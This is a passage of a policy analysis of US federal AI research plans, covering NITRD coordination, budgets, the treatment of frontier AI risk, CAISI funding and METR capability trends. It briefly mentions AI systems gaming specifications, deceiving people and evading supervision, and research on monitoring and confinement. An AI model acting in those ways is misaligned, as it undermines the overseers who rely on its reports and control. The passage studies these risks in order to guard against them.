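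The verdict is plausible anyway, because NITRD costs little. Even if the office's 17 people cost $10 million a year, which is probably an overestimate, that would be less than 0.1% of the $11.6 billion that agencies reported for fiscal 2025. Preventing one redundant $10 million project a year would cover it. Small agencies also get access to experts they could not afford to employ, and researchers get public directories of AI programmes and test facilities. PCAST also valued the office's institutional memory, comparing it to a flywheel that keeps work going when administrations change.

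All this could be true even if NITRD had never changed a research budget. Evidence that it had would be a documented case like the earlier example, in which the Department of Energy drops a dataset because NIST is already building one. A working group's notes would record when officials discovered the overlap, and budget records would show the money moving to a topic the group had recommended. Ideally, the officials would also confirm that they had no other reason for the change.

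NITRD gave examples of its own impact in its fiscal 2023 supplement. After participants in a joint workshop concluded that robotics needed better simulation, the AI company DeepMind bought the physics simulator MuJoCo and made it free. This helped researchers, but it used DeepMind's money, not federal funds. Five agencies also joined an advisory committee for the Department of Energy's exascale supercomputing project, which is evidence that they talked to each other but not that any of them changed its spending.

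A better example is Athena, an AI research institute that NSF and the Department of Homeland Security fund together. It belongs to a network of institutes funded jointly by several agencies, and pooling money is at least a budget decision. According to the National Science and Technology Council, agencies other than NSF provided 46% of the network's $118.5 million in fiscal 2023. In the 2025 request, their share was 14% of $72.3 million, mostly because the Department of Agriculture's contribution fell from $40 million to $4 million. But NSF leads the network and might well have found the same partners without NITRD.

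The Council's list of joint AI activities includes another promising case, in which NSF, NASA and two parts of the Department of Energy jointly paid for a National Academies study of foundation models in science. This saved money if the agencies had planned separate studies, but the list does not show that they had. The AI working group's own NITRD page is even less informative, listing as "coordinated activities" only four requests for public comment and two 2019 workshops.

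When agencies explained budget changes of more than $10 million between fiscal 2024 and 2025, none mentioned advice from a working group. DARPA cited programmes that had started or finished. NIST attributed a requested $43.5 million increase for AI to an initiative in the president's budget. The Pentagon attributed part of a $37.8 million rise in communications research to "an oversight" in reporting. However, the explanations are brief, and few officials would attribute a budget change to a monthly meeting.

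If AI's share of research spending rises in the next few years, the White House memorandum for fiscal 2027 will be a more obvious cause than NITRD coordination. No NITRD working group can tell agencies where to concentrate their research money, but the directors of OMB and OSTP did so in that memorandum. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reports that they chose AI, quantum science and a few other fields.

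Officials may well have merged programmes or moved money after a NITRD meeting without publishing anything about it. PCAST was in a good position to ask them for examples, but its review contains none. PCAST recommended that the coordination office find ways to measure its success, and suggested counting requests for information, meetings and web hits. These counts would show whether people pay attention to NITRD, but not whether any agency has changed its plans.

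## How the plans treat the risks of advanced AI

A government plan could matter a great deal for safety research, since companies have less reason to pay for it than for better products. Critics disagree about whether the plans give it too little attention or too much. All three plans cover it mainly in Strategy 4, on the safety and security of AI systems. Officials have kept that strategy since 2016 but have rewritten the part about frontier AI risk, and the newest version asks for less specific research than the oldest.

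### From a research list to a warning

The first plan, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), lists four reasons why AI is hard to make safe. Environments can be too complex to test fully, systems can change as they learn after release, programmers can give them the wrong goals, and people can respond to them in unexpected ways. The strategy ends with a short passage on long-term safety, about software that might one day rewrite itself without human programmers. It calls for research on four things:

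- monitoring that checks whether a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals;
- confinement, which keeps a system contained while people evaluate it;
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want;
- value frameworks that provably resist self-modification.

This was a respectable agenda for 2016, and it drew on published work such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The White House report that accompanied the plan also discussed that paper, according to *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

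Officials did not treat the problem as urgent. They wrote that most researchers thought general AI, which would match people across a wide range of tasks, was "still decades away". As MIRI also recounts, President Obama had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence approaching. None of the three plans includes such a benchmark in its safety strategy.

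*The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) repeats the long-term passage word for word and adds that methods for containing AI must keep pace with its capabilities. It also names specific programmes, including three from DARPA and its counterpart for the intelligence agencies that deal with attacks on AI systems. Another entry covers federal guidance on automated vehicles. Officials did not link any of these to the four long-term topics.

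In its 2023 plan, the National Science and Technology Council was much blunter about the danger. It named "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", the hard-to-predict effects of building AI into all parts of daily life, and specification gaming, in which a system meets a numerical target without doing the task its designers intended. But the Council dropped the four research topics and wrote only that these risks are hard to quantify and "need additional research", which gives grant officials very little guidance on what to fund.

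| Safety strategy | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term danger | Self-modifying software | Same text | Existential risk from general AI, societal dependence, specification gaming |
| Research requested on it | Four topics | Same four topics | "Additional research" |
| Programmes named | NASA fault detection, a DARPA cybersecurity contest | DARPA and intelligence programmes on attacks, vehicle guidance | None |
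| Money for safety research | None | None | None |
| Milestones | None | None | None |

The only dollar figure in the 2016 strategy is the $70,000 that Lockheed Martin spent testing NASA's fault-detection software on a transport plane.

Other parts of the 2023 strategy are more useful. The Council asked for mathematical proofs that AI systems stay within safe limits, tests for large systems built from many AI components, and "appropriate metrics for goal alignment". Under Strategy 1, it also asked for ways to explain the outputs of large models. Agencies could fund much relevant work under these headings. But listing specification gaming among the long-term risks was a mistake, since officials had already treated wrongly specified goals as an ordinary engineering problem in 2016.

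Strategy 1 of the same plan describes general-purpose AI as a "vision" for research to move toward. The Council never discussed whether safety research should stay ahead of that work, or what agencies should do if safety research fell behind. Officials could have asked the Council's subcommittee, whose duties included watching for "important technology milestones".

### No line for safety in the budget

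NITRD's spending reports don't show how much agencies spend on AI safety, because none of the 12 program component areas that PCAST lists is for it. A grant to study how a language model reaches its answers could be counted under AI, cybersecurity or software quality, along with everything else in that category. Before 2016, agencies had a category for dependable software, called High Confidence Software Systems, which was probably the closest to a safety category.

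According to PCAST, the current categories explicitly include research on trustworthy AI. That term usually covers privacy and fairness too, and agencies don't report a separate figure for it. PCAST's proposal to separate research on a technology from research that uses it would not isolate research on controlling AI, because a grant to make a model more capable and a grant to make it easier to control would both count as research that advances AI.

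Nobody can use these figures to show whether the government spends enough on frontier AI risk. Agencies could produce a rough number by searching their grants for keywords, as NIH already does for computing research, but they would first have to agree on a definition of AI safety. Crash avoidance in self-driving cars, for example, is AI safety, but it is not what people worried about loss of control mean by the term.

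### What safety groups asked for

OSTP received more than 60 responses to its 2022 request for comments, and the National Science and Technology Council reported that most of them touched on the ethics or safety strategy. In one response, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2022), a research organisation that works on extreme risks, argued that AI would cause harm more often as its use spread, and more severe harm as people relied on it for higher-stakes work. The institute thought that using AI in crucial sectors such as agriculture, and using general-purpose systems across many sectors, could make catastrophe more likely.

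The institute asked for a "dynamic" safety programme under Strategy 4. It expected that some existing methods would work on more advanced systems and that researchers would have to adapt others, so it said they should start before those systems arrived. The advice is sensible but easy to agree with and then ignore, because it specifies no experiment, amount of funding or date. Most of the submission was about other matters, including certification schemes, whose interests AI should serve, and cooperation with rivals such as China to avoid a race towards unsafe military AI.

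The 2025 request drew a much larger response, with 332 submissions in NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had already answered the earlier request about the AI Action Plan. ARI (2025) wanted the United States to stay at the forefront of AI while ensuring that powerful systems "are reliable and stay under human control".

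By 2025, groups concerned with AI risk were presenting safety largely as a source of national strength. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, began its *Response to OSTP RFI* with economic growth and scientific discovery and then turned to foreign adversaries. It asked for a plan that would advance responsible innovation and preserve American leadership.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a defence think tank, asked agencies to fund high-risk projects on the robustness, reliability, interpretability and explainability of AI, partly because the military cannot easily depend on systems it does not understand. It also proposed prioritising research that companies have no commercial incentive to do or publish. That is a good test for federal funding, and some safety research clearly passes it. For example, a company that studies how its own model deceives people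 may prefer to keep the results private.

This way of arguing probably suits an administration that wants AI dominance, but it could skew the choice of research. Work on reliable military AI only partly overlaps with work on loss of control. Even if a model identifies vehicles in satellite images almost perfectly, researchers learn very little from that about whether a more capable model would try to evade supervision.

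In 2024 PCAST, the reviewer closest to the process, gave privacy, bias, misinformation, tampering and misuse as examples of AI problems that NITRD could address. It did not include loss of human control, so criticism of the plans on that risk comes mainly from outside government.

### Too little caution or too much

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, thinks instead that the plan puts too much emphasis on risk. In its 2025 *Comments to OSTP and NITRD*, ITIF complained that risk reduction is a theme of many of the nine strategies, as if benefits would follow once the government had dealt with the risks. It pointed out that making AI safer does not guarantee that people can use it or that it will spread to the places that need it most.

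ITIF's complaint about the emphasis on harm is fair about the tone of the 2023 plan, which opens with the need to manage AI's risks, but less fair about its contents. Strategy 1 has ten lines of work over six pages, mostly on making AI and its hardware better. Strategy 4 has two lines of work over two pages, with one paragraph on long-term risk. The same plan can contain too much general language about harm for ITIF and too little specific research on frontier AI risk for the safety groups.

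ITIF's own research proposals are more compatible with safety work than its complaint suggests. It gives the example of a chatbot that the Veterans Health Administration was testing with diabetic patients. The agency can prioritize accuracy and reliability, and it will find many ways to improve them in the technical literature, such as better document retrieval or warnings when the system is unsure. But the literature rarely shows which of these makes the most difference in practice. ITIF wants the government to fund studies that connect design choices to measured performance, and the same kind of study could show which safeguards stop a model from doing something dangerous.

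ITIF also wants research that creates new data, while the plan mostly discusses sharing existing data. AI developers may run short of good public text and are turning to model-generated text. Such text tends to leave out rare cases and can contain invented facts, and models can get much worse if it replaces real data entirely. ITIF asked for research on how to mix real and generated data safely and on collecting better data in neglected fields such as education and public health, and the case for this research doesn't depend on whether the plan is too cautious.

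In *The White House AI R&D Strategy Offers a Good Start* (2023), Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, welcomed the plan's attention to present harms over "far-off concerns". She would presumably not want much more space given to existential risk. But she thought officials had largely missed the power of a few large companies over AI research. The plan proposed to give more academics access to advanced computing, but those companies control much of the computing and fund and employ many of the researchers. Wider access could leave the companies' dominance intact or even deepen it.

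This criticism also matters for safety, because the National Science and Technology Council wanted broader access to large models partly so that more researchers could look for their flaws. If academics need a company's servers and permission to do so, the company has some say over what they can examine. The AI Action Plan goes further in this direction. According to the copy in AGORA, it recommends partnering with "leading technology companies" to provide researchers with computing, models and data. Still, researchers can probably find more problems with restricted access than with none.

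Myers West's main remedy is stronger enforcement of existing laws against companies that release untested products. That is outside the scope of a research plan, and the Council explicitly left regulation to other documents.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with nearly 130 partner organisations from industry, universities, civil society and the media, argued in its 2025 submission for keeping the plan mostly as it is. It asked officials to retain all nine strategies because they had bipartisan support, balanced opportunities against risks and drew on many disciplines. Continuity helps researchers whose projects outlast a presidency, but keeping nine equal strategies would also preserve the plan's failure to set research priorities.

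The Partnership did want changes within the strategies, and its clearest safety request was for research on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, because tests for ordinary chatbots do not adequately measure an agent's reliability. It also asked for continued support for the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing centre, arguing that companies under pressure to release products have too little incentive to test them thoroughly. The Business Software Alliance, an industry trade association, also wanted the institute's work to continue, according to R Street.

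### Safety work outside the plans

Officials can reply that safety work was never limited to the research plan. The Department of Commerce kept its AI testing centre, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. A month later, the White House assigned it several tasks in the AI Action Plan.

The Action Plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". AGORA's copy of the plan recommends that DARPA lead a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, control and robustness against attacks. It also proposes a hackathon for academics to look for weaknesses in AI systems, and meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to share what they have learned about testing.

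The recommendation improves on the 2023 safety strategy by naming the agencies that should do the work. The programme's stated purpose is to make AI predictable enough for defence and other high-stakes uses. The recommendation does not list preventing loss of control as a goal, although research on control systems could help with that. It also has no budget or deadline.

The House Science Committee's figures imply that CAISI had a budget of about $11 million in fiscal 2026, before the requested rise to $27 million for fiscal 2027. Agencies estimated their total AI research spending at $4.2 billion for fiscal 2025, almost 400 times as much. The $11 million is not the whole federal safety effort, since CAISI mainly tests models and other parts of government also do safety research. But it is very little for the main federal centre that tests frontier models, and the requested increase would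 be a substantial improvement.

The reply therefore answers the charge that the government is ignoring the subject, but it does not show that the work is large enough. Researchers also still lack a public account of how testing at CAISI, grants from the National Science Foundation and DARPA's programme are meant to fit together, and a strategic plan would be a natural place to provide it.

### A three-year plan in a fast field

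In 2024 PCAST found that updating strategic plans every three years was "not well matched" to the pace of computing research or to annual budgets. The same review noted that artificial general intelligence was "not yet demonstrated". This was a cautious description, not a forecast, but it gave readers little reason to expect AI to improve as fast as it did over the next two years.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR reported on 20 November 2026 that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). Public models now reach up to 27 hours. The figure for March 2025 was about an hour, but METR has since moved to newer and harder tasks,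 so the doubling time can't be calculated from these two figures.

Doubling every 3.6 months would mean ten doublings in a three-year planning cycle, or roughly a thousandfold increase. A horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 14 years of full-time work. This calculation only extends the trend, which could slow, and METR's tasks are largely in software. But even at half the pace the horizon would grow 32-fold, so a plan that was accurate when OSTP published it could be badly wrong about what AI can do by the time the next one is published.

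Some parts of a plan stay current for longer. Monitoring and confinement were on the 2016 list, and control was still a research priority in 2025. Frequent rewriting would also cause problems, because doctoral students and laboratories need several years of steady funding. The assumptions about timing went out of date, such as the 2016 view that general AI was decades away, and these affect how much money safety research gets and how soon.

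A yearly plan would not solve the problem alone, because budgets take time to reflect a plan's advice. The first budget that the 2023 plan could influence took effect 17 months after the plan came out. At METR's current rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double almost five times in that period.

PCAST suggested short, frequent reports to supplement the longer ones. OSTP could use them to revise its assumptions about AI capabilities every few months without changing the research topics. Agencies would also need some uncommitted money to start work on a newly discovered danger before the next budget.
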